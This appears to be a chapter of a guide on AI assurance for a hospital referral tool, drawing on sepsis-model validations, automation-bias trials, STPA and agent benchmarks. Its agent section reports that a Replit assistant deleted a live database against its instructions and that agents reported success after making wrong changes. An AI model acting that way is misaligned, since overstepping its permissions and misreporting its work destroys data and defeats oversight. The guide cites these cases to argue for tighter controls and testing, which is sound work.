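The best-documented gap between a developer's figures and behaviour in use involves a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built the model to score every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

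*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and about 12% of those alerts were correct. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model by then.

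Epic had tested its model, and an auditor who asked for a validation would have found one. Epic's results and the Michigan team's differ mainly because they defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition. But an alert does little good if a doctor is already treating the patient, and an auditor couldn't detect that problem from a recorded AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

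Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and the results have been more encouraging. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original version, running in the background at the same sites, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. Epic now advises customers to validate the model locally, according to a company statement quoted by Vaidya. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, by Epic's own count.

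Even with an accurate AUC, a hospital still has to find out which alert threshold to use and what share of its sepsis patients will get a warning. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The model also can't give a reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and at Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Perhaps no tool could have given a useful warning about them, but counting them as missed would reduce Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%, which is the share of all its sepsis patients who would get a warning.

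The way alerts reach staff can matter as much as the model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently during 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Using the highest relevant score from each stay, they got an AUC of 0.86. When they instead tested hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. They then simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after the first one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, and the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They attribute this drop to early false alarms silencing the alerts that would have come as patients became ill. They used the version without local tuning, so a tuned model might do better. But the mute setting is not part of the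 model, so testing the model alone would not reveal its effect.

A passing result from before deployment can also become outdated. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had met acceptance criteria the organisation set in advance, and nobody changed the models or their cut-offs during the study.

| System's task | AUC before use | AUC from the seventh month of use | Calibration slope before use | Calibration slope from the seventh month |
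|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a move to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Supporting diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Predicting bad outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks match what happens to patients. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. Calibration slipped within the first six months, while the AUCs of the first two systems hardly moved, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. The decline was associated much more strongly with missing and delayed input data than with changes in patient demographics, so the hospital seems to have changed more than its patients did.

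This is one researcher's study of one organisation. Kopanitsa excluded any system whose owners retrained it or adjusted its cut-off, so the results apply only to systems left unchanged after approval. Well-maintained systems may perform better over time, which would support good process.

Care can improve after a model is introduced, even if the model predicts less well than its vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes such a case in two children's emergency departments. After the departments introduced the model, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. They also received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though this result was borderline, and deaths fell from 6% to 4%, which could be chance. The researchers compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes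 at the hospitals may explain some of the improvement.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, found something similar with a language-model system that looks for side effects of cancer treatment in clinical notes. Its F1 score was 0.92 on old notes and 0.72 to 0.79 during a three-month silent run, although the later test also covered harder questions, such as how severe the side effect was. In a separate randomised experiment, staff who used the system saved nearly three minutes per note and agreed with one another more often. A hospital that judged the system only by its lower F1 score might have rejected a tool that helps its staff.

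### The defence of process checks

The limits of testing don't justify accepting process evidence on its own. Defenders of process checks can argue, with some truth on each point, that tests miss rare failures, that suppliers can game them, and that they cover only what somebody thought to test.

The argument from rare failures rests partly on the number of cases that testing would require. To show with 95% confidence that a serious failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without one. The hospital, with 10,000 referrals a year, would need three years, and the supplier would probably have updated the software by then. The Cruise accident was a failure of this type, since ordinary test driving is unlikely to include a person trapped under a stationary car. But a good hazard review can identify the situation, and engineers can then stage it in a simulator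 or with a dummy to see what the car does. It is unknown whether a process audit would have prompted anyone to consider the situation in advance, because Surve and colleagues worked backwards from the accident.

In the sepsis case, one hospital had 2,552 patients with sepsis in less than a year, which is more than enough to measure sensitivity directly. Process evidence deserves the most weight when failures are too rare to count, and very little when, as here, a hospital could count them in a few months.

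A supplier that knows the test cases can also game them by tuning its product to them. A process audit can find out who chose the cases and whether the developers had seen them, but paperwork is at least as easy to game. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assurance for "performative compliance", and Surve and colleagues give an example in their invented company, which records controls as implemented without any evidence that they operate. The Epic gap arose without any suggestion of cheating. An independent test on cases the supplier has never seen would protect a buyer better than a process audit.

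The argument that good process finds unforeseen problems has the best support. In the document-labelling pilot, interviews revealed that the team had barely consulted the intended users and had built something nobody was asking for. The tool failed in testing and never went into use. Kim and colleagues think that an assessment at the planning stage would have made this failure cheaper, and an accuracy test probably wouldn't have caught the problem. At the housing agency, an end user told them that there was no way to find out what effect the model had on people.

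However, this benefit comes from the open-ended questions of a risk audit, and certification is a compliance audit. Compliance audits deal less well with the details of a particular setting, according to *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) from CDEI, a UK government advisory body. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that the organisation carried out a risk assessment, but does not necessarily repeat it or notice what it missed.

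From 2021, Amsterdam developed a system to pick out welfare applications for fraud checks, following emerging best practice at considerable expense. Officials revised the system when tests revealed bias. When they then piloted it on live applications, they found that some bias remained, including against women, and abandoned it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

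The decisive evidence came from watching the system handle real applications in the pilot. Critics of process checks can rightly point out that years of careful work did not produce a fair or effective system, so a certificate awarded just before the pilot would have given applicants very little information. Defenders can rightly reply that the careful work included the pilot, and that the city was willing to act on a bad result.

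### Questions to ask about a certificate

A buyer can find out whether anyone examined behaviour by asking the supplier these questions.

1. What does the certificate cover? It should include the product on sale and whatever the product depends on. Meridian's left out the network that tells its robots to stop.
2. Did anyone run the system, or did the auditor only read records? If someone ran it, the buyer needs the test report and the version number.
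3. How did the testers decide what the right answer was, and did they count alerts that came too late to help?
4. What result would have been a failure, and who chose that figure before the test?
5. Whose cases did the testers use, and at what cut-off? A result from another hospital may not carry over, as the alert settings of 14 and 37 show.
6. Did the test include missing data, muted alerts and the staff who respond to them?
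7. What is the latest result from live use, and how old is it?
8. When did a check last stop or change something? A supplier that can describe a release it delayed, and the result that made it do so, has shown that its process responds to behaviour.

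## Writing requirements for the whole system

A supplier's certificate does not cover the hospital's nurses or its booking software, and neither does a test of the model. The hospital therefore has to write requirements for the whole system itself. It can do so in five steps:

1. State the purpose and the operating conditions.
2. List the harms.
3. Trace how the model, software, users and procedures could together cause each harm.
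4. Set a limit on each harm.
5. Divide each limit among the parts.

### Purpose and operating conditions

The hospital is buying the referral tool so that patients with the disease see a specialist sooner. "Patients with the disease see a specialist within 14 days of referral" is therefore a better statement of purpose than "flag urgent letters", which describes what the tool does. Staff can also count how many patients are seen in that time.

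Operating conditions are the inputs, users, places and circumstances for which the hospital approves the tool. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*, a guide from MITRE, begin with a system's scope, its intended use, its interactions with its environment and other systems, and foreseeable misuse. For the referral tool, the result might look like this:

- **Inputs:** typed letters in English about adults, scanned clearly enough for the software to read.
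- **Users:** nurses who have completed the training, with at least two on duty every weekday.
- **Places:** the hospital's outpatient clinics, but not its emergency department.
- **Circumstances:** up to 60 letters a day, with the software version and decision cut-off that the hospital tested.
- **Foreseeable misuse:** a manager treats the absence of a flag as a reason to reject a referral.

Each condition needs a way to detect cases outside it and an instruction for what to do with them. "Adults only" has no effect unless the software or a clerk checks the date of birth. *Statement 27*, part of the Australian Government's guidance for its agencies, similarly requires them to measure performance across various operating conditions, and to test that the system rejects out-of-range calibration settings and explains why. If someone moved the cut-off outside the range the hospital had tested,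 the software should not run.

Narrow operating conditions make a test easier to pass. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* gives the example of a medical transcription tool that is tested on studio-quality audio but then has to handle accents, background noise and interrupted sentences. If the supplier excluded all of these from the operating conditions, the test result would be valid but of little use to a clinic. The hospital should check a sample of last year's letters against its draft conditions. If 5% fall outside them, 500 patients a year need another route to a specialist.

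### Tracing how the parts cause harm

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the ways a system could cause harm. Its standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Older methods mostly look for parts that could break. According to the *STPA Primer*, STPA also covers accidents in which nothing breaks but the parts interact badly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the method models a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and that these controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents.

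The analysis starts by identifying losses and hazards. For the hospital, the loss is that a patient's disease gets worse during an avoidable wait. Two hazards could lead to this loss: a patient with the disease is in the routine queue (H1), or the urgent clinic is too full to see flagged patients within 14 days (H2).

Next, the team draws the control structure. The software reads a letter and flags it or doesn't. A nurse confirms or dismisses each flag, and the booking software offers urgent appointments to the patients whose flags the nurse confirms. Everyone else joins the routine queue. The drawing should also show feedback, and here it shows that some is missing, because nobody tells the nurse what happened to patients whose flags she dismissed.

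The team then asks how each command could become unsafe. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a command can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early. The Handbook recommends writing each finding as a five-part sentence that states the controller, whether it gives the command, the command, the context and the hazard. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a note from a Japanese industry association, illustrates this format with an aircraft's automatic brake. For the hospital, one such sentence would be "The software does not give a flag when a sick patient's letter is unreadable (H1)."

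Finally, the team works out why each unsafe command might happen and writes a requirement to prevent it.

| Command | How it becomes unsafe | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags a letter | No flag for a sick patient | The scan is unreadable, so the software files the letter as routine | The software marks the letter "not assessed" and sends it to a nurse the same day |
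| Nurse confirms a flag | The nurse dismisses a correct flag | Only one flag in twelve is correct, so she expects false alarms | Nurses keep at least 90% of correct flags |
| Booking software offers an urgent appointment | The offer comes too late | Flags outnumber appointments | The software alerts the clinic manager when the wait reaches ten days |
| Nurse reads the "not assessed" letters | The readings stop | The nurse responsible goes on leave | A manager gets an alert about any letter still unread after one working day |

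The last row exists only because of the requirement in the first row. A new safeguard creates new ways for the system to fail, so the team has to repeat the analysis after adding one.

The unreadable letter also shows that a system can cause harm even when every part works as intended. The tool is right not to score a page it can't read, the nurse reads the flagged letters as instructed, and the booking software puts flagged patients first. As a result, the sick patient with the unreadable letter goes to the back of the queue. Before the hospital bought the tool, this patient would have waited about as long as anyone else.

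STPA takes a lot of expert time, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* notes that it is used mainly in safety-critical fields such as aviation. A hospital could reasonably do a smaller version in a day or two with a nurse, a specialist, someone from the supplier and a booking clerk, who may be the only one who knows where unreadable letters go.

### From a limit on harm to limits on the parts

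Suppose the hospital requires at least 75% of sick patients to see a specialist within 14 days, so no more than 50 of the 200 can wait longer. The tool's score of 180 out of 200 is above the required 150, but it is based on the assumption that the software can read every letter and that nurses act on every correct flag.

Now suppose that 5% of letters are unreadable and go to the back of the queue, the model finds 90% of the sick patients among the rest, and nurses wrongly dismiss 10% of correct flags. Even if the clinic has enough appointments, the number of sick patients it sees in time is:

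200 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 153.9

The system finds about 154 patients, or 77%. Of the 46 it misses, 10 have unreadable letters, the model fails to flag 19, and nurses dismiss the flags for 17. The model causes fewer than half of these misses, so testing it alone would not reveal most of them.

This multiplication is exact if the hospital measures each rate on the sick patients who reach that stage. In practice, the rates usually come from separate tests on different letters, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent. If poor scans come mainly from practices with many elderly patients, sick patients may be more likely to have unreadable letters. If 15% of their letters were unreadable instead of 5%, the system would find only 138 sick patients. Multiplying can also underestimate how many the system finds. If the vague letters that nurses tend to dismiss are mostly ones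 the model never flags, nurses will wrongly dismiss fewer than 10% of the flags they see, and the system could find up to 171.

Dependence between errors does the most harm when one part is meant to back up another. Suppose a second nurse, who found 80% of sick patients in a separate test, reads all the unflagged letters. If her errors were independent of the model's, she would find about 15 of the 19 sick patients it missed. She may find fewer, because those patients' letters may be hard for anyone to interpret. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists acting as first readers found 84% of cancers on average. Second readers found only 20 (38%) of the 52 cancers that a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI system, had missed. They could see the first reader's marks, which may explain part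 of the shortfall.

The referral system finds 77% of sick patients, which is above the 75% limit, but with only 200 sick patients the lower 95% confidence bound is about 72%. The system would need to find about 162 of them for the bound to exceed 75%. The hospital could reach that number by lowering the model's cut-off to reach 95% sensitivity, but this would add about 1,400 false alarms. Or a nurse could read the 500 unreadable letters each year on the day they arrive, perhaps after phoning the practice for a clean copy. If she found 8 of the 10 sick patients among them, the system would also reach 162. Even sending all 500 patients straight to a specialist would take far fewer appointments than lowering the cut-off.

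The hospital can now divide the limit among the parts of the system. The supplier must show that the model finds at least 90% of sick patients among readable letters, and no more than 5% of letters may be unreadable. Nurses must keep at least 90% of correct flags and find at least 80% of the sick patients whose letters the software can't read. A named person must be responsible for each figure. The parts' failures may be dependent, so the hospital must also test the whole system, even if every part meets its limit. Robbins and colleagues recommend testing components individually, then as a system, with users and in operational settings.

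The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in an American food-assistance programme. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors get corrected. If staff review only what the AI flags, lowering either rate to 60% while the other stays at 80% leaves 17 jurisdictions meeting the accuracy target. An agency that spends its whole budget on better detection may therefore overlook an equally large gain from better correction.

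### Behaviour that accuracy does not measure

**Unreadable and out-of-scope inputs.** The hospital should test the software with blank pages, letters about children, letters in other languages and two patients' letters scanned together. The software should mark all of these as "not assessed". The requirements should also limit how many ordinary letters the software may refuse, because refusing difficult cases improves its score. If it refused letters for 15 of the 20 patients it misses, its sensitivity on the remaining letters would rise from 90% to 97%, even though it found no more patients.

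**Handover to a person.** A usable requirement specifies what triggers the handover, who receives the case, how quickly they must act, what information they see, and what happens if nobody responds. "The system escalates to a human when uncertain" omits most of these details.

**Workload.** The tool's 2,140 flags a year come to about 41 a week. If the clinic has 45 urgent appointments a week, it can cope even if nurses confirm every flag. The lower cut-off produces 3,620 flags a year, or about 70 a week. If nurses confirmed them all, about 250 patients would be waiting after ten weeks, which is more than five weeks' worth of appointments, so a more sensitive model would make sick patients wait longer. The workload limit should cover the model's instructions as well as its cut-off, because Yorke found in an experiment that rewording the instructions can greatly change how much work reaches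 human reviewers.

**Consistency.** Two patients with the same letter should get the same result. For a tool built on a language model, the hospital could submit 500 letters five times each and require the same answer every time for at least 99% of them. It should repeat the test after making small changes that don't affect the meaning, such as using a different date format. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that most handled technical faults well but many were sensitive to rewording of their instructions. A consistency requirement is not enough on its own, because a tool that never flags anyone would meet it.

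### Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer as their main safeguard. Reviewers tend to accept automated advice and overlook evidence against it, and this automation bias makes the safeguard weaker than it looks.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who were offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores in the affected cases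 by about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI output, but not by enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists saw mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

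Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases caught most of the AI's incorrect recommendations, though they relied on some, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague. They corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew who had read the scan first, and 13.6% when they did not.

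These experiments can't provide an error rate for the referral tool, because they plant errors in half the cases, far more than in most real systems. Reviewers might do better because there is more to notice, or worse because the planted errors are unusually convincing. The hospital's nurses also face a different problem, since 92% of the tool's flags are false alarms and the most dangerous mistake is to dismiss a correct one. Second readers in the breast-screening study dismissed 13 of 316 correct flags, or 4%, but the sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's screening programme accepted 1,077 of 2,233 prompts to reconsider a scan, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether they were right to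 decline the other 1,156. The 10% dismissal rate in the hospital's calculation is a guess until the hospital measures it.

A nurse who reads only flagged letters can't catch the patients the tool misses. "A human reviews every AI decision" is false in a system like this, because nobody reviews the tool's decisions not to flag a letter.

How the reviewer sees the AI's output affects the result. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment with a simple classification task, in which people with AI assistance made errors on 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 4% for people working alone. A warning that the AI could make mistakes reduced this only to 32%, though it helped more once the assistance ended. More specific cues may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors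 that tested two cues: ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other language models. Scores rose by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Hiding the AI's answer may be better still for the difficult cases that a system hands over to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people reviewed 122 items on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. The better of two forms of AI help raised reviewers' accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right, but did not clearly raise it where the AI was wrong. In a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing reviewers the search results and evidence without the AI's verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The hospital could try highlighting the relevant sentences in a letter and leaving out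 the score.

Whatever the design, the requirement should apply to the reviewers' results. The hospital could mix letters with known diagnoses into the nurses' ordinary work and require the nurses to keep at least 90% of the correct flags.

### Requirements for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. Suppose the hospital wants an agent that reads the letter, looks up test results, asks the family doctor for anything missing and books the appointment.

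If each step succeeds with probability *p*, failures are independent and the agent can't recover from mistakes, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. To complete 90% of 20-step tasks, it would need about 99.5% per step. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of *s* is log(*s*) / log(*p*). An agent therefore has an even chance of completing about 13 steps at 95% reliability per step, and about 69 at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small improvements per step make a large difference in long tasks.

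Real agents' success rates often differ from what this formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single tasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. One reason is that the grading did not recheck every intermediate step. Another is that a model that succeeds on the early tasks in a chain tends to succeed on the later ones.

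Long tasks can also go worse than the separate results suggest. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking the Residual* that coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began from a correct version of the software, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which an agent that had made one mistake often never recovered and seldom noticed the mistake. The formula helps show how demanding a long task is, but a requirement should set a limit for the complete task and be checked by running that task from start to finish.

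An average success rate can hide unreliable behaviour. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest averages 50%, as does an agent with an even chance of success on every task. The hospital could send the first agent's failing tasks to staff, but it could not predict when the second would fail. The measure pass^k shows this difference. It is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. With 20 attempts at each task, the first agent scores 50% and the second about one in a million. The similarly named pass@k counts tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds, so a supplier may prefer to quote it.

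*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not quoted here | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | not quoted here | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B completed almost nine in ten tasks at least once, but only about one in nine every time. Among the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested, the share of tasks completed at least once in five attempts ranged only from 85% to 92%, while the share completed in all five ranged from 42% to 86%. Retries don't solve this for the hospital, because an agent that books the wrong patient has already done harm.

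Agents are also poor at deciding when to hand over. In 219 failed runs on the longest chains, the models asked for clarification or reported a problem only seven times, and otherwise submitted a wrong answer. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents know when to proceed, divert the work or stop. Where the work should have been diverted, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of their three attempts at every task. The software around the agent should therefore trigger the handover, for example when a patient's name and hospital number don't match.

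Limits on permitted actions need to be separate from limits on success. The hospital could sort the booking agent's possible actions into three groups:

- **Allowed:** read the record of the patient named in the letter, request missing results with a standard message, and book a free urgent appointment for that patient.
- **Allowed after a nurse approves:** move or cancel an existing appointment.
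- **Forbidden:** change a diagnosis, alter any other patient's record, or edit its own permissions or activity log.

Access controls should enforce these limits wherever possible. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An account without permission to delete records would have prevented this whatever the model did. Some limits are harder to enforce this way, such as booking only for patients who need an appointment, so the hospital also has to check what changed in its records. Li and colleagues inspect the records after each run, and a refund task fails if the agent changes an unrelated customer's order. The agent's report isn't enough, because agents sometimes reported success after making the wrong change.

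Rabanser and colleagues keep rule violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still score well on average. They also argue that requirements should become stricter as agents get more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a nurse who checks every booking, but it shouldn't make bookings alone.

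### Three model requirements and common drafting faults

The figures below are invented, but each requirement has the six parts that allow a system to fail it.

| Part | Early appointments | Letters the tool can't assess | The booking agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of patients with the disease who see a specialist within 14 days | Share of such letters that a nurse reads by the end of the next working day | Changes to records outside the permitted list |
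| Value | At least 75% | At least 95% | None |
| Population | Every referral in a year, including unreadable letters | 300 test letters, including blank pages, poor scans and letters about children | 3,000 simulated referrals, some designed to provoke forbidden actions |
| Conditions | The approved version and cut-off, with normal staffing and holidays | Staff add the letters to the ordinary post without telling the nurses which they are | The agent's real permissions, on a copy of the hospital's systems |
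| Certainty | The lower 95% confidence bound clears 75% | No more than eight failures, which puts the lower bound above 95% | No violations in 3,000 runs, which shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 |
| Consequence | Nurses go back to sorting every letter | Nurses read every unflagged letter until a retest succeeds | The agent loses permission to change records until staff find and fix the cause |

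Robbins and colleagues insist that requirements be testable. The most common fault is untestable wording, such as "staff will exercise appropriate oversight". A quick check is to give two people the draft requirement and the same ten case files. If they disagree about which cases pass, the wording needs revising.

Another mistake is to set a requirement for one part of the system that another part can undo, such as a sensitivity target for the model with no limit on how many of its flags are wrongly dismissed. Requirements can also conflict. A hospital that demands 95% sensitivity from this model but has only 45 urgent appointments a week probably can't meet both requirements.

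A requirement based on an average can also hide poor results for a small group. "The average wait will be under 14 days" could be true while most of the 200 sick patients wait for months, because the average depends mostly on the other 9,800 patients. Drafters also often leave out the cases that a system refuses or can't read, and these may include the patients it harms most.

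## Setting a minimum level of performance

The hospital's draft requires its referral tool to have a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 75%, but these numbers are invented. To set numbers it can defend, the hospital has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues set out these four choices in their paper on the AI Act's accuracy requirement. They call them "techno-normative" because each is partly technical and partly a judgement about which harms are acceptable. People mostly argue about the last choice, although the first three can largely decide the outcome.

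### The value judgements behind a score

**Choosing a metric.** Every metric weights some errors relative to others. Accuracy counts a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. For rare conditions, a common alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. At the hospital, each missed patient lowers sensitivity by 1/200 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,800, so balanced accuracy counts one miss as equal to 49 false alarms. At a specialist clinic where one patient in five has the disease, it counts one miss as equal to only four. Both ratios follow from how common the disease is among the patients tested, and nobody at either place chose them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that such metrics stop the common category from dominating the rare one but don't settle how much worse one kind of error is than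 the other.

**Balancing metrics.** Developers often combine precision and sensitivity into an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × found / [(1 + β²) × found + β² × missed + false alarms]

Here "found" is the number of sick patients the tool flags, and β² is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. The usual version, F1, sets β to 1. F1 is 0.34 for a version of the tool with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which misses 60 patients, and only 0.15 for a version with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which misses 20. Even F2, which developers use when they want to favour sensitivity, is higher for the version that misses 60, at 0.49 against 0.31. β has to be 10 for a miss to count as much as 100 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that an outsider would struggle to work out what values such a score contains, and that a weighted sum is easier to read.

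Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately makes the trade-off visible, but the hospital still judges which error is worse when it sets one minimum more strictly than the other. It also has to decide whether a tool that performs better than the nurses on one measure and worse on the other is good enough. *Statement 12* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to choose several complementary metrics and document the trade-offs between them. An agency buying security software, for example, would have to decide whether it is worse to miss a cyberattack or to treat a legitimate user as a threat.

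The choice of test cases determines which kinds of patients the hospital will notice errors for. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which gives the test set the same proportions of, say, men and women as the full dataset. This becomes difficult with several characteristics. If the hospital divides its 200 sick patients by sex, three age bands, and city or rural practice, it gets 12 groups averaging about 17 patients, and some may have only two or three. A test set can have the right proportions for each characteristic separately and still contain almost no older women from rural practices. Developers can also easily overlook relevant characteristics, such as the camera used to photograph a mole or the software a family doctor uses to write letters.

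Some patients will have several letters. If the developers have seen any of a patient's letters, the hospital should keep all of that patient's letters out of the test. Otherwise, the test will partly measure how well the tool handles patients whose letters were used to develop it.

Developers often use bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in a score. They draw 10,000 referrals at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate the sensitivity on this sample, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which patients happened to be included, but it can't show anything about kinds of patient who were never in the data.

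The minimum level of performance depends on the job the system will do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up of high-risk patients, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough.

### Different methods, different numbers

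The hospital could derive its minimum sensitivity from human performance, the existing procedure, a limit on tolerable risk, the relative harm of different errors, or a regulator's figure. The table uses invented findings to show how much the resulting minimums can differ.

| Basis | What the hospital finds or decides | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Average nurse | In a test with plenty of time, nurses find 85% of sick patients on average | 85% |
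| Best nurse | The highest-scoring of ten nurses finds 92% | 92% |
| Existing procedure | In ordinary working weeks, nurses sorting letters by hand find 80% | 80% |
| Tolerable risk | At most one avoidable death a year, if one in 20 missed patients would die because of the wait | 90% |
| Cost of errors | One miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the tool must do no more harm than sorting by hand | 85%, with a specificity of at least 75% |
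| Regulator's figure | Whatever the rule requires, if there is one | Set by the rule |

The lowest and highest figures differ by 12 points, or 24 sick patients a year. A supplier could therefore choose whichever method gives the figure it wants, so the hospital should choose the method before it knows how the tool performs.

### Comparison with people

A human comparator is easy to explain and answers a question that patients are likely to ask, but human performance varies. Haenssle and colleagues (2018) asked 58 dermatologists to identify melanomas in images, and they averaged 86.6% sensitivity and 71.3% specificity. Brinker and colleagues (2019) tested 157 German dermatologists on a different set of images, and they averaged 74.1% sensitivity and 60.0% specificity. A supplier's system could comfortably outperform the second group and still fall well short of the first.

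The average nurse's performance can be a reasonable comparator. If the hospital assigns letters to nurses at random, it is what a patient can expect, and any improvement on it helps patients overall. The best performer is a fairer comparator when patients can see that person and the tool would take this option away.

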